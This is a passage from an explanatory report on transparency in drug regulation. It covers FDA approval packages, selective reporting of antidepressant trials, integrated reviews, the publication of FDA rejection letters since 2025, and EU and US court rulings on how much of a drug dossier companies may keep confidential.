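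Five of the six unpublished trials tested one drug, vilazodone. The researchers found no selective reporting for the two newest drugs. The sample had only four drugs, so one company's conduct can shift the result a good deal.

Two trials of desvenlafaxine show a subtler problem. Both failed on the primary outcome. The only article that published them pooled their results, handled dropouts by a different method from the one in the FDA's review, and reported a statistically significant effect. When Turner and colleagues pooled the same two trials using the results in the FDA's review, the effect size was 0.10 and could easily have been due to chance. Readers can spot this only if they know which method the company chose beforehand, and they can find that in the FDA's statistical review.

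The researchers also ran the comparison using only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved, and the inflation almost disappeared. That version probably makes the journals look more accurate than they were. The FDA chooses which doses to approve partly by how well they did in trials, so the narrower analysis leaves out many of the disappointing results that companies had a motive to hide.

Several things changed between the two groups of drugs. Journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, the 2007 law required companies to register trials publicly and post basic results, and lawsuits and the 2008 paper drew attention to antidepressants. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part in the improvement but accept that publicity alone might have produced a substantial one.

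### Packages that are missing, late or hard to read

For eight of the 12 older antidepressants, Turner's group relied on paper copies that colleagues had obtained through freedom of information requests. Someone repeating the work on another class of older drugs might have to start the same way.

OpenTrials (2016), a project to collect scattered information about clinical trials, looked for packages missing from the FDA's drug website. Its team downloaded everything on the site, including letters telling companies that the agency had approved an existing drug for a new use. OpenTrials reports that it matched the letters against the packages and found combinations of drug and use that had no package online. The law probably explains part of this gap, since it requires automatic posting only for new active ingredients. The project asked readers to send in any packages they had, or to request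 them from the FDA, and warned that the agency usually replied with some version of "we'll get to it".

The FDA has missed its deadline even where the law sets one. In *Letter to FDA Addressing Recent Failures*, Barbehenn, Carome and Wolfe asked the agency on behalf of the consumer group Public Citizen to release every package within three months of approval, which is about three times as long as the statute allows for a new active ingredient.

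Approval packages can be hard to use even when they are online. The FDA posted many older reviews as scanned pages, which a computer can't search until someone converts them to text. Participants in the 2020 workshop complained that the agency was still inserting tables as images. Packages are also so long that important safety information has sometimes been effectively buried in them, as Herder and colleagues concede. The *BMJ* has published two guides to using them, *How to access and process FDA drug approval packages* (Turner, 2013) and *How to use FDA drug approval documents for evidence syntheses* (Ladanie, Ewald and colleagues, 2018). Trained researchers can use the packages, but few doctors will try. *Experts recommend increased visibility for regulatory analysis of primary clinical trial data* (Craven, 2025) reported a proposal by researchers in Beijing that regulators publish their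 reviews on academic platforms, next to the investigators' own papers.

### Why did only one company volunteer its trial report?

Even a complete package contains the FDA's account of the trials, not the company's full reports. In January 2018 the agency started a pilot to publish parts of those reports. According to Johnson & Johnson's *ERLEADA*, a page about the company's prostate cancer drug, the FDA planned to include up to nine applications in the pilot.

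The FDA set cautious terms for releasing clinical study reports. Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases First Clinical Study Report For Approved Janssen Drug* (2018) quotes Janet Woodcock, then head of the FDA's drug centre, as saying that the agency would redact the reports itself and release no data on individual patients. It would publish only the reports of the pivotal trials, which had supported approval. Companies could decline to take part.

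All but one company declined. Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, agreed to publication of its clinical study report for Erleada, which the FDA released in March 2018. The report covered a single trial and ran to 1,062 pages, according to Pink Sheet's *Erleada Clinical Study Report Is First Release In Drug Review Transparency Pilot*. Industry groups warned that such releases could compromise patients' privacy and reveal commercial information, Pink Sheet reported. By July 2019, the agency was asking companies what would persuade them to agree (FDAnews, 2019). It formally ended the pilot in March 2020, according to Brennan (2020), *FDA Ends CSR Pilot, Plots New Approach for Disclosing Study Reports*.

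The FDA's closing statement, carried by Healthcare Purchasing News, pointed out that regulators in different countries work under different laws and standards of transparency. The more important difference was that EMA made publication mandatory, while the FDA asked for volunteers. CenterWatch reported that EMA released more than 3,000 documents on 50 medicines, or 1.3 million pages, in its first year of publication. Companies gained little by volunteering, since the FDA's approval didn't depend on it. Many were also applying to EMA, which in 2018 was publishing the same kind of report with or without their consent. Their fears about confidentiality may have been sincere, but they probably weren't decisive.

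### One review in place of several

As the pilot faltered, the FDA said it would focus on a new kind of review. It complained that under the old system, each discipline repeated much of what the others had written, and reviewers spent time on formatting that they could have spent thinking about the drug. The reasons for a decision involving several disciplines could be hard to find. In the new integrated review, the team meets early, agrees on the main issues and writes about them jointly.

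FDA's *New Drugs Regulatory Program Modernization* (2024), a notice inviting comments, describes the template. An executive summary gives the decision and the balance of benefits and risks, and an interdisciplinary assessment examines the key issues. The agency expects these two parts to fully explain its decision. Supporting analyses go at the back, along with separate reviews by anyone who disagrees with the final decision or significant parts of the main text.

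The first integrated review, in 2019, was for the HIV drug Dovato. Herder and colleagues report that the FDA published no individual reviews of Dovato because nobody had written any. They call this a loophole, because the 2007 law requires the FDA to publish the documents its staff generate, and Congress hadn't imagined that the staff would stop generating them. They also argue that a jointly written text could count as an unlawful alteration of each reviewer's work. Two of them had organised a protest to the agency, signed by 54 academics and researchers.

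FDA staff replied in a letter to the same journal that integrated reviews do not circumvent the agency's legal duties, and Doshi, Morten and Herder (2020) answered them. No court had ruled on the point when the critics wrote.

Companies wanted the detail too, since they study old reviews to predict how the FDA will treat their next drug. Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Integrated Review Document Would Dramatically Downsize Public Information* reported that companies asked the agency to keep the individual reviewers' comments, and that some commenters worried about "groupthink". It also noted that the FDA's drug centre had stopped routinely posting minutes of its mid- and late-stage meetings with companies.

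After several years of reading the new documents, Livornese (2024), a lawyer who uses FDA reviews in her work, made a more specific complaint in *CDER Wants YOU to Tell It How to Improve the Integrated Review*. She had found mathematical and other objective errors in the underlying reviews, and an integrated review gives the results of analyses without the working, so a reader can't easily follow how the FDA reached its conclusion. She also can't always tell what individual reviewers thought or why they accepted a company's argument.

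The FDA answers that the new document has as much detail as the old ones, without the repetition, and that it records disagreement. The workshop participants generally liked the new process and found the document easier to navigate and clearer about the reasons for a decision. But some said that the accounts of individual trials had lost detail about efficacy and safety.

The FDA's template has room for differences of opinion and how the team dealt with them, but the agency firmly commits only to recording those still unresolved when it makes its decision. Suppose an FDA statistician distrusts the company's explanation for the heart pill's 600 dropouts, argues about it for two months and then gives way. Under the old system, she would probably have set out her doubts and calculations in her own review. In an integrated review they may never appear, since she no longer disagrees. The FDA's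 workshop summary acknowledges that a reviewer's scepticism about missing data might not count as a dissent and so would go unrecorded. EMA's instruction to drop resolved doubts from the uncertainty sections of its reports has much the same effect.

MacGregor and colleagues raised this problem when they published their count. Most of the disagreements they found were between disciplines or with managers, the kinds that a jointly written text is most likely to obscure. Someone could repeat the count on integrated reviews, but a fall in recorded dissent would be hard to interpret. It might mean that teams were settling their differences earlier, as the FDA intends, or that they had stopped writing them down.

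Herder and colleagues would have preferred the FDA to keep the individual reviews and write better summaries of them. Livornese wanted both sets of documents online, arguing that the individual reviews already exist. If she is right, posting them would take the agency very little work. But the Dovato case and the FDA's notice that the new document replaces separate reviews suggest that there are often no individual reviews to post.

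The FDA now uses the integrated review for drugs with new active ingredients, new biological medicines and some new uses of existing drugs, and in 2024 it planned to extend the format further. The review is part of what FDA slides call a streamlined action package. The legal deadlines haven't changed, but in 2025 the agency cut the staff who post packages and answer information requests. Some later returned. In July 2025, Wicks and Butler found that the FDA still had a backlog and had not yet posted some packages.

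## What is published when a drug is refused, withdrawn or sent back?

The FDA publishes an approval package only when it approves a drug. It used to publish nothing about a drug it rejected unless the drug was later approved, so the public had only the company's account of what had gone wrong. In 2025 the FDA began to release its rejection letters. It paused the releases in April 2026 after a drug company objected, resumed them in July, and appeared to have paused them again by November. EMA publishes its reasons for refusing a medicine, and usually publishes something about applications that companies withdraw.

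### Who needs the reasons for a refusal?

In the United States, a refusal is often not final. The FDA sends the company a complete response letter, which lists the reasons it can't approve the application in its present form and often the changes needed. The company can then resubmit. *Complete Response Letters*, a guide by the consultancy Avalere Health, reports that 37% of applications for drugs and biological medicines drew such a letter in the FDA's 2018–2022 funding cycle.

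Suppose the FDA refuses the invented heart pill because of the 600 dropouts and wants a second trial. The company could truthfully announce that the agency had asked for more data. Its shareholders would struggle to tell whether the delay would last months or years. Patients invited to join the second trial wouldn't know what the FDA had thought of the first, and a rival with a similar pill might repeat the mistake on its own volunteers. BioPharma Dive explains that stock-market rules require listed companies to tell investors about a rejection, but that companies typically share limited information and sometimes leave out the FDA's more damaging comments.

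Doctors also need the reasons when a company has applied to add a new use to a drug already on sale, because they can prescribe it for that use anyway. Barbara Mintzes, a pharmacy professor at the University of Sydney, said access to the letters would particularly help patients in these cases, The Rheumatologist reported.

### Refusals and withdrawals in Europe

A company that expects EMA's committee to vote against its medicine can withdraw the application first. If withdrawing kept the assessment secret, most companies facing refusal would probably do it, but EU law mostly prevents that secrecy. A company that withdraws before the committee gives its opinion must tell EMA why. EMA then publishes those reasons and its assessment report, if it has one by then, after removing commercially confidential information. Less is therefore published when a company withdraws early.

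According to Craven's *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (2026), EMA usually publishes a refusal EPAR, an assessment of the withdrawn application, or a question-and-answer document, depending on the circumstances. The FDA has no counterpart to any of these.

Craven was reporting on a paper in the *Journal of Law and the Biosciences* by Gabriela Lenarczyk of the University of Copenhagen and her colleagues. The paper contrasts the FDA's letter, which is "raw and granular but redacted", with the more narrative EPAR. The FDA writes its letter to the company, which already knows the application, so the objections are specific but the letter may not tell an outsider much about the trials. An EPAR describes the trials, but the company has had a chance to suggest changes to the wording.

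The public may be told that a drug application failed without learning much about why. *New drug submissions in Canada* covers 272 new active substances that the country's regulator, Health Canada, considered from December 2015 to the end of 2022. Fifteen were not approved, mostly because companies withdrew. In 11 cases, the company withdrew after Health Canada had found deficiencies in the data that would have ruled out approval, and the regulator generally gave few or no details of these deficiencies.

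### Why did the FDA keep quiet for so long?

The FDA has long treated even the existence of a pending application as confidential. In *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*, a post on an FDA law blog, the lawyers Karst and Torrente (2015) called this one of the basic tenets of drug development. Because of this confidentiality, the FDA couldn't answer when a company blamed a refusal on an overcautious or arbitrary regulator. Karst and Torrente suspected that the agency's frustration over this, more than concern for public health, explained its interest in publishing the letters, though they conceded that the frustration might sometimes be justified.

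FDA Law Blog's *Putting the “Complete” Back into Complete Response Letters* criticizes the FDA for withholding the detailed reviews behind these letters, even from the applicant. The letter is therefore probably the fullest account of a refusal that anyone outside the agency will get.

In 2010 an FDA task force proposed publishing the letters as the agency sent them. Companies replied that the letters contained confidential information about unapproved drugs and that the FDA couldn't legally release them without the owner's permission (Gaffney, 2015, *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected*). The agency did not act on the proposal. Scott Gottlieb, commissioner during President Trump's first term, also favoured publication but dropped the idea. *An Incomplete Response*, a Life Science Leader column by Josh Morrison of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner, quotes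 a post in which Gottlieb wrote that the obstacle was the number of staff needed to redact the letters, and had never been industry's objections.

### What companies left out of their press releases

While the letters were still secret, FDA researchers, who had access to them, measured how much of their content companies made public. Peter Lurie, then an associate commissioner, and five colleagues published the results in the *BMJ* as *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015). They took all 61 applications for which the FDA's drug centre first issued a complete response letter between August 2008 and June 2013. They looked for a press release about each one on company websites, through search engines and in the US stock-market regulator's database of filings (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2015).

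The researchers divided every letter and press release into statements and sorted these into seven subject areas. They counted how many of the FDA's statements had a match in the company's release. The test was lenient, since a company's statement counted as a match if it covered the same issue.

| What the letters contained | Number | Matched in a press release |
|---|---|---|
| All reasons for not approving the drug | 687 | 93 (14%) |
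| Reasons concerning efficacy | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Reasons concerning safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Letters calling for a new trial of safety or efficacy | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| Letters reporting more deaths among treated patients | 7 | 1 (14%) |

Companies issued no press release for 11 of the 61 letters, and for another 13 the release matched nothing in the letter, according to The BMJ's *The many problems of the research enterprise* (2015).

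The 14% figure is the share of the FDA's reasons that companies passed on. It does not measure how many of the companies' own statements were true. Lurie said that these were typically accurate but incomplete. When the FDA cited the study in 2025, it wrote that companies "often misrepresent" its reasons, a stronger claim than Lurie's. Still, an accurate press release can mislead readers. Lurie told The Rheumatologist that only a minority of the releases made clear that the company could not start selling the drug.

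Karst and Torrente objected that the numbers lacked context. The letters gave an average of about 11 reasons each, and the researchers hadn't established how many of these mattered to investors. They also hadn't shown that every refusal was significant to the company, and a large firm may have little reason to announce a setback to a minor product. These criticisms of the 14% figure are fair, but they apply much less to the last two rows of the table, because a new trial can delay a company by years and patients would want to know about extra deaths. The two lawyers also called the study advocacy by a "hardly unbiased agency". The researchers did work for the FDA, and outsiders couldn't check their matching while the letters remained secret.

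Companies have disclosed even less about refusals at an earlier stage. If an application is too deficient to review, the FDA may send a refuse-to-file letter instead of starting an assessment. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) examined 103 of these letters. Companies had disclosed receiving 16 of them, and had disclosed 35 of the 644 reasons given across all 103. Most of the reasons were scientific problems rather than missing forms. The 2010 task force had wanted to publish refuse-to-file letters as well, but the policy the FDA announced in 2025 covers only complete response letters.

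### The letters since 2025

On 10 July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters. All of them concerned drugs the agency had since approved, and many were already in an FDA database, as Bloomberg Law's *FDA Will Share Rejection Letters Drugmakers Often Conceal* (2025) pointed out. The main benefit was that readers could now find the letters in one place.

The second batch, released on 4 September, mattered more. It contained 89 letters from 2024 onwards about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn. Wicks and Butler (2025) noted in *Radical Transparency, Act II* that the public had never had access to such letters. The FDA also promised to release new letters promptly after sending them, and to publish older ones on withdrawn or abandoned applications in batches.

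Companies now had to write their press releases knowing that the FDA might soon publish its letter. The law firm Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) warned that shareholders could compare the two and cite any discrepancies in lawsuits. The policy's most useful effect may be to give companies a reason to be candid, even about letters that few people will read, but this depends on companies believing that the letters will be published. Repeating Lurie's comparison on refusals since September 2025 could test whether press releases have become more candid.

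On 20 April 2026, the FDA received a citizen petition, a formal request for it to change its policy, according to *Engaging With FDA's New Complete Response Letter Policy* (Rodel, Rubin and Runsten, 2026). The law firm Covington & Burling filed it for a drug company that it did not name. The FDA stopped posting new complete response letters that month, but the health department confirmed the pause only in July, to Fierce Biotech. Days later, on 10 July, the FDA posted 14 letters, the oldest dated 23 April, Fierce Biotech found. A spokesperson then said that the pause was over and that the agency had been strengthening how it reviews and redacts the letters.

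The resumption seems to have been brief. On 12 November, Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the agency appeared to have paused the releases again. The letters already online are still useful to researchers, but outsiders can't count on the agency publishing future ones.

A firmer legal basis might settle the matter. In April 2026 Makary asked Congress to amend the federal drug statute to explicitly allow the FDA to release the letters' contents. He left the agency in May. The FDA has also been working on a regulation that would widen the commissioner's power to publish the letters and end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential. In July Fierce Biotech described the rule as already proposed. But RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*, from a professional society for regulatory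 staff, listed it among the rules the agency planned to issue, and Craven still called it planned in late August.

Congress could act when it renews the law that lets the FDA charge companies fees, which it is due to do by the end of September 2027. Nobody yet knows who will run the agency by then. The White House withdrew its nominee for commissioner in November 2026, and a Democratic-controlled Congress will probably decide on the next one, according to *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton* (Gardner, 2026).

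### What does the FDA black out?

Ropes & Gray's *FDA Makes Good on Promise to Publish CRLs for Unapproved Drugs* (2025) found that the FDA generally left its clinical criticism readable in the September batch, including its account of failed safety or efficacy measures and its advice on how to address them. The agency heavily redacted the passages on laboratory and animal studies, product quality and labelling, sometimes removing whole sections. It also blacked out the names of factories where inspectors had found problems.

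Wicks and Butler saw the same pattern in the letters that the FDA had long included in approval packages. If a company announces that the FDA's only concern was a fault at a supplier's plant, an outsider may be able to confirm from the letter that the FDA had no clinical objection, but she can't judge how serious the fault was or find out whether the plant makes other drugs.

The FDA published a letter explaining why it had turned down glepaglutide, a drug from the Danish company Zealand Pharma. According to BioSpace's *FDA Drops Another Cache of Heavily Redacted Rejection Letters*, Zealand had already disclosed many of the details in December 2024. The letter added little news, but it let readers check the company's account against the FDA's and credit Zealand for its openness.

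The letter on RP1, a cancer treatment from Replimune, concerned a more heated dispute. After the FDA rejected RP1 in July 2025, 22 experts involved in its trial publicly answered the agency's specific concerns and defended the trial's design. Once the letter was published, outsiders could also read the FDA's side in its own words. Some analysts had also raised the possibility of political interference from the head of the FDA's biologics centre. The letter was less useful for judging that, because the FDA had removed the signatory's name from each letter in the September batch, though it had left the names in the July batch. A signatory's name isn't a trade secret, and readers had good reason to ask who had made the decision in a case like this.

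The FDA's letter on Disc Medicine's drug bitopertin revealed a purely scientific objection. The company had relied on a biomarker, a laboratory measurement that stands in for how patients feel or function. Citeline's *US FDA Inconsistency?* reported that the FDA said the company had not shown that the biomarker was associated with any clinical benefit. Another company planning to use the same biomarker could avoid a trial by reading the letter.

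### Industry's objections and the replies

Companies and their lawyers argue first that the FDA is breaking the law. According to the April petition, publication violates federal statutes protecting confidential information, and the FDA changed its interpretation without giving anyone a chance to comment. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, told a conference in June 2026 that releasing letters on unapproved drugs also violates the agency's own regulations, according to RAPS's *Expert: FDA’s real-time release of CRLs may violate law*.

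Herder, one of the critics of the integrated review, had argued the opposite some years earlier. In a commentary quoted by RAPS, he wrote that existing law already gave the FDA enough flexibility to explain its decisions, including some rejections, although new legislation might strengthen its position. Industry seems to have the stronger argument on procedure. Lurie's own team wrote in 2015 that publication would probably require the FDA to change its regulations, and ten years later the agency started publishing without having done so. Whether a carefully redacted letter contains confidential commercial information is a separate question that depends on how the law defines that term.

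The second objection is that rivals will exploit the letters. Karst and Torrente pointed out that companies already monitor public listings of studies on generic drugs to see what competitors are doing. Hogan Lovells' *FDA releasing complete response letters for drugs and biologics* warns that even a redacted letter can contain hints about a company's technical difficulties or patent strategy.

This is plausible, but the harm to the company is hard to separate from the benefit to everyone else. The FDA says that secrecy leads companies to repeat one another's mistakes, and Lenarczyk calls refusals "a source of regulatory knowledge". A rival that avoids a failed trial design gains a competitive advantage and also spares volunteers a trial that would have shown nothing. Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) reported that investors and analysts broadly supported the disclosures, and that small companies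 with less regulatory experience might benefit most.

The most reasonable complaint is that the FDA chose the redactions without giving the company a formal role. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026), the petition cited confidential details that the agency had failed to remove from earlier letters and asked for companies to have a say before publication. The FDA could agree to this without ending the policy, since EMA and the NRC both let the company propose what to withhold and still publish.

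Lenarczyk and her colleagues would give the companies much of what the petition asked for. She told Craven that the FDA could adopt a short notice process. A company would identify each passage it wants withheld by page and line and explain why it is confidential, and the FDA would make the final decision. In their paper, she and her colleagues also call for a fixed deadline for posting each letter, so that companies could not use the notice process to delay publication. If the redactions made a letter unreadable, the FDA would add a short, neutral summary of why it had not approved the drug.

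These proposals are also relevant to Gottlieb's problem of staff time. Lenarczyk thinks deadlines and summaries depend mainly on workflow and resources, while going back through old letters on unapproved drugs would take more. She suggests starting with a pilot on the most prominent original applications. Morrison's column raises the possibility of using AI to help with redaction. If companies made page-and-line claims, they would do much of the first pass instead of the FDA, but FDA staff would still have to check each claim, as EMA staff do.

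## How much of a drug dossier do the courts let companies keep secret?

The April 2026 petition claims that the FDA breaks the law on confidential information by publishing its rejection letters. What counts as confidential depends on the jurisdiction. In the EU, a company that wants part of its dossier kept secret has to identify the passages and explain how releasing them would harm it. In the United States, courts mainly ask whether the company has kept the information private, although the agency must also foresee some harm from releasing it. In Canada, the company has to prove that an exemption from disclosure applies, and a 2014 law lets the health minister give researchers confidential trial data.

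### EMA's refusals before 2010

In June 2007, researchers at the Nordic Cochrane Centre, a Danish group that reviews medical evidence, asked EMA for trial reports and protocols on two weight-loss drugs, orlistat and rimonabant. They wanted to re-analyse the trials because they believed published accounts of drug trials were often biased. EMA refused, and they complained to the Ombudsman.

Over the next three years, EMA gave several reasons, which the European Ombudsman listed in the decision closing the case. It first cited the companies' commercial interests. It then said that TRIPS, the international agreement on intellectual property, required it to protect trial data, and that the file on one drug ran to about 500 volumes and would take too long to redact. It also said that redaction would leave nothing useful, and that evaluating medicines was its own task and "not a shared responsibility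 with the general public".

In October 2009 the Ombudsman's staff inspected the file on the 15 studies the researchers wanted. They found no marketing plans and nothing about the drugs' composition or manufacture. The studies closely followed published guidelines on trial reports. EMA had argued that rivals could work out a company's long-term strategy from the reports, but the Ombudsman doubted they would learn much more than from EMA's own published assessments. In May 2010 he found that EMA's refusal to release the studies was maladministration. EMA accepted his reasoning that August and agreed to release them.

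In September 2008, while rimonabant was still on sale, the French drug bulletin Prescrire also asked for documents on how the company and regulators were managing the drug's risks. EMA sent a 68-page assessment by the Swedish regulator with 65 pages completely blacked out, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decisión en el asunto 1877/2010/FOR*. (Prescrire counted the equivalent of 61.) EMA's only explanation was that it had removed confidential information.

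EMA later told the Ombudsman that it had blacked out most of the report because it thought Prescrire hadn't asked for those parts. The Ombudsman replied that the law allows cuts only under its listed exceptions, and called EMA's behaviour "confused and confusing". By then the documents were of little practical use. Soon after EMA sent the report, its committee recommended suspending rimonabant, which had caused depression and suicidal thoughts in some patients, and Prescrire gave up. If EMA had included a redaction statement of one or two sentences, Prescrire would have known that most of the missing pages weren't secret.

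EMA adopted a new access policy in November 2010. Under guidance it wrote with the national agencies, it can generally release the data in trial reports, and it considers redactions only in exceptional cases, such as when a study design is innovative. Prescrire's *European Medicines Agency* (2022) reports that from 2011 EMA granted almost all of the bulletin's requests, which numbered about 40 a year.

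### How the European test works

Suppose a researcher asks EMA for the trial report on the invented heart pill, and the company wants to black out the table showing what happened to the 600 dropouts. Under Regulation 1049/2001, EMA has to release the table unless an exception applies. The relevant one here protects commercial interests.

The table does not qualify just because it concerns a commercial product. In a case about the drug Translarna, the General Court (2018), the EU's lower court, explained that an institution refusing access must show how disclosure could "specifically and actually" harm the protected interest. The risk must be reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical. A company that wants EMA to apply an exception must give the same kind of explanation.

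The public-interest override becomes relevant only if disclosure would cause such harm. The General Court held that EMA did not have to weigh the benefits of releasing the Translarna report, because nothing confidential remained after EMA's redactions. The exceptions also apply passage by passage, so a secret assay on one page doesn't justify withholding the others.

### The first lawsuits ended without an answer

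In 2013 EMA decided to release three trial reports on Humira, AbbVie's anti-inflammatory drug. AbbVie sued, and InterMune sued over documents on its own medicine. In April a judge ordered EMA to withhold the documents until the court decided the cases. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned the interim orders in November.

Neither case produced a ruling on whether trial reports are confidential. AbbVie and EMA settled in 2014 and agreed on redacted versions of the three reports, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on own-initiative inquiry OI/3/2014/FOR*. A settlement like this gives researchers part of the reports, but any other company can still bring the same argument.

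The litigation also affected requesters who were not party to it. In July 2013 EMA refused to send Prescrire two reports on the antibiotic cefuroxime, citing the cases before the General Court. Prescrire then asked the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, which sent the reports.

### Should a whole trial report be presumed confidential?

The General Court ruled against three companies on 5 February 2018. PTC Therapeutics wanted to stop EMA from releasing the report of its main trial of Translarna, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. MSD Animal Health objected to the release of five toxicology reports on Bravecto, a veterinary medicine, according to Sidley's *Highest European Court Confirms No Presumption of Confidentiality Over Documents* (2020). Pari Pharma's case concerned documents on its medicine Vantobra.

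Another drug company had requested the Translarna report, so PTC had some reason to worry about competition. But when EMA consulted PTC about what to redact, PTC insisted that the whole report was confidential and refused to mark individual passages. EMA made its own redactions, removing batch numbers, details of equipment and laboratory methods, discussions with the FDA about the trial's design, and dates that might identify patients.

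PTC argued that trial reports should enjoy a general presumption of confidentiality. EU drug law lists what EMA must publish, including the assessment report and the patient leaflet. PTC said legislators had already balanced openness against companies' need to recover their investment when they drew up that list, so EMA should presume everything else was confidential. Anyone requesting a document could still try to show that the presumption didn't apply to it. PTC added that redacting reports line by line was extremely burdensome, and that companies would be less candid with regulators if they feared disclosure.

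EU courts had accepted such presumptions before, including for antitrust investigation files. The General Court pointed out that those files belonged to ongoing proceedings and that antitrust law restricts who may see them. EMA's procedure for Translarna had ended a year before the request arrived. EU drug law also doesn't restrict access to the file, and it expressly applies Regulation 1049/2001 to EMA's documents. The law lists documents that EMA must publish, and the court treated that list as a minimum. It also held that the work of redacting a report doesn't justify withholding it.

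As a fallback, PTC argued that every part of its report was in fact confidential. It said a rival could use the report as a "road map" to win approval for a similar drug, and that the assembled report was worth more than its separate parts. The judges found these claims too vague. PTC hadn't shown that its methods were new, and a rival would still have to develop its own drug and run its own trials. Translarna also had ten years of market exclusivity.

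The court may have underestimated what a rival can learn. A report that uses only standard methods can still show which measurements worked and which patients dropped out, and that could save a competitor an expensive mistake. But PTC never identified the pages that would reveal this, so a judge would have had difficulty protecting them.

### The Advocate General sides with the companies

PTC and MSD appealed to the Court of Justice. Before the court rules, an Advocate General may publish an independent opinion, which the judges don't have to follow. In September 2019, Advocate General Gerard Hogan supported the companies. According to Sidley's *Transparency vs. Confidentiality of Commercially Sensitive Information* (2019), he thought the General Court was wrong to reject the presumption and wrong to conclude that releasing the reports wouldn't harm the companies' commercial interests. cep's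 *Third party Access to Documents of the EU Medicines Agency* notes that he advised the Court of Justice to set the PTC judgment aside. Prescrire and 42 other organisations signed an open letter warning of the consequences if the company won.

The Court of Justice dismissed both appeals on 22 January 2020. It held that an institution may use a general presumption but never has to (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court confirms the right of access to documents*, 2020), so EMA was entitled to examine each report individually, as it had done.

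The judges then said a company wanting to keep data secret must explain the nature, purpose and scope of the data to EMA, in enough detail for a court to understand how disclosure would foreseeably cause harm. A general warning that rivals might misuse the data isn't enough. PTC had not identified the sensitive passages to EMA, and MSD had not identified its own even during the General Court proceedings.

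The company also has to make its case before EMA decides. PTC and MSD submitted witness statements after the decision, but the judges held that a court can assess EMA's decision only on the information EMA had at the time. A company therefore can't refuse to mark confidential passages and then produce its evidence in court after EMA rules against it. This is probably the most useful part of the judgment for outsiders, because it gives companies a strong reason to make narrow claims early.

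The Court of Justice made it easier in one respect for companies to keep documents secret. The General Court had written that disclosure must "seriously undermine" commercial interests, but the higher court corrected this, holding that the harm need not be serious, as The IPKat's *The right of the public to access documents* (2020) reported.

Because a presumption is optional, the ruling also left open whether EMA could in principle apply one to trial reports in future. Prescrire criticised the court for not firmly ruling this out, and the full title of the case note *We Can Only Presume* (2021) describes the relationship between commercial interests and presumptions as "shrouded in mist". Still, EMA would have trouble justifying such a change. The EU's 2014 regulation on clinical trials requires it to publish trial reports after authorisation, and in a separate case brought by Amicus Therapeutics,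 the General Court treated that requirement as clear evidence against any presumption.

### What have the courts protected since?

Companies can still keep information secret when it is technical and EMA has redacted it narrowly. *EU General Court* (Bollen, 2026) describes a case about Comirnaty, BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine. The Commission had authorised it on condition that the company supply more data on the active substance and the finished vaccine. A member of the public asked for documents about that condition, and EMA released three of them with redactions.

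The General Court read the unredacted versions and found that the missing passages were detailed numerical test results that drew on BioNTech's know-how. It accepted that rivals could use them to save time and money. It held that the requester had to show how disclosing these particular figures would serve an overriding public interest. General concern about vaccine safety wasn't enough, especially as EMA had already released most of the relevant information and conclusions.

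This is awkward for the requester, who has to explain the value of numbers he hasn't seen, although the judges had read them. An appeal was pending in March 2026.

The same court was stricter about contracts in July 2024, when it ruled on the European Commission's agreements to buy Covid-19 vaccines. The Commission had withheld parts of the agreements from members of the European Parliament, and the court found that it hadn't adequately explained how releasing certain clauses would harm the manufacturers (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024). These included clauses on donating and reselling doses, and the definition of "wilful misconduct" in some of the agreements. The two rulings are consistent because the Commission couldn't show a specific harm from releasing those clauses, as EMA had when it linked specific numbers to a specific advantage for rivals.

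### What American law counts as confidential

The US Freedom of Information Act also gives the public a right of access by default, and an agency that refuses a request has to justify the refusal if the requester sues. The Act's Exemption 4, which covers companies' information, treats trade secrets separately from other confidential business information.

Courts define trade secrets narrowly. In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v FDA* (1983), a case about trials of artificial lenses for the eye, the federal appeals court in Washington limited the term to secret, commercially valuable plans, formulas, processes or devices that are used in making a product and result from innovation or substantial effort. A manufacturing recipe fits this definition, but the results of safety tests don't, so companies usually have to rely on the second category to protect trial data.

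For 45 years, courts applied to that category its own harm test. Under *National Parks v Morton* (1974), information that a company had to submit was confidential only if releasing it would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future. The Supreme Court rejected this test in *Food Marketing Institute v Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper asked how much money individual shops received from food stamps.

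The majority gave "confidential" its ordinary meaning. Information qualifies at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has received it under an assurance of privacy. The court didn't decide whether that assurance is essential. Three justices would also have required that disclosure cause genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests.

The company with the heart pill could easily meet the majority's definition, because it has never published its dropout table and gave it to an agency that promises in its rules to protect confidential commercial information. In Europe, the company would still have to explain how a rival could use the table.

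Congress had already brought back a form of harm test in 2016 by requiring agencies to foresee harm before withholding anything. Lower courts then disagreed about what this means for Exemption 4. One federal judge in California held that the loss of confidentiality is itself the harm, which means the test would almost never stop an agency from withholding confidential information. Another judge required harm to the company's business.

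In *Seife v FDA* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York adopted the stricter reading, under which information can be withheld only if disclosure would foreseeably harm the company's commercial or financial interests. Charles Seife, a journalism professor, had asked for records on eteplirsen, another treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. He still lost, because the court accepted that rivals could use the withheld trial details. The European judges had rejected much the same argument about Translarna, but the cases aren't entirely comparable, because PTC had tried to protect a whole report while Seife was contesting redactions.

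American courts also don't weigh the benefit to patients of releasing trial data against the company's interest in secrecy. In another *Public Citizen v FDA* case (1999), about drugs that companies had stopped developing for health or safety reasons, Public Citizen argued that disclosure would stop other firms from repeating dangerous trials. The court refused to weigh that benefit. Officials also have a personal reason for caution, because they commit a federal crime if they disclose confidential business information without legal authority.

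### The Vaughn index

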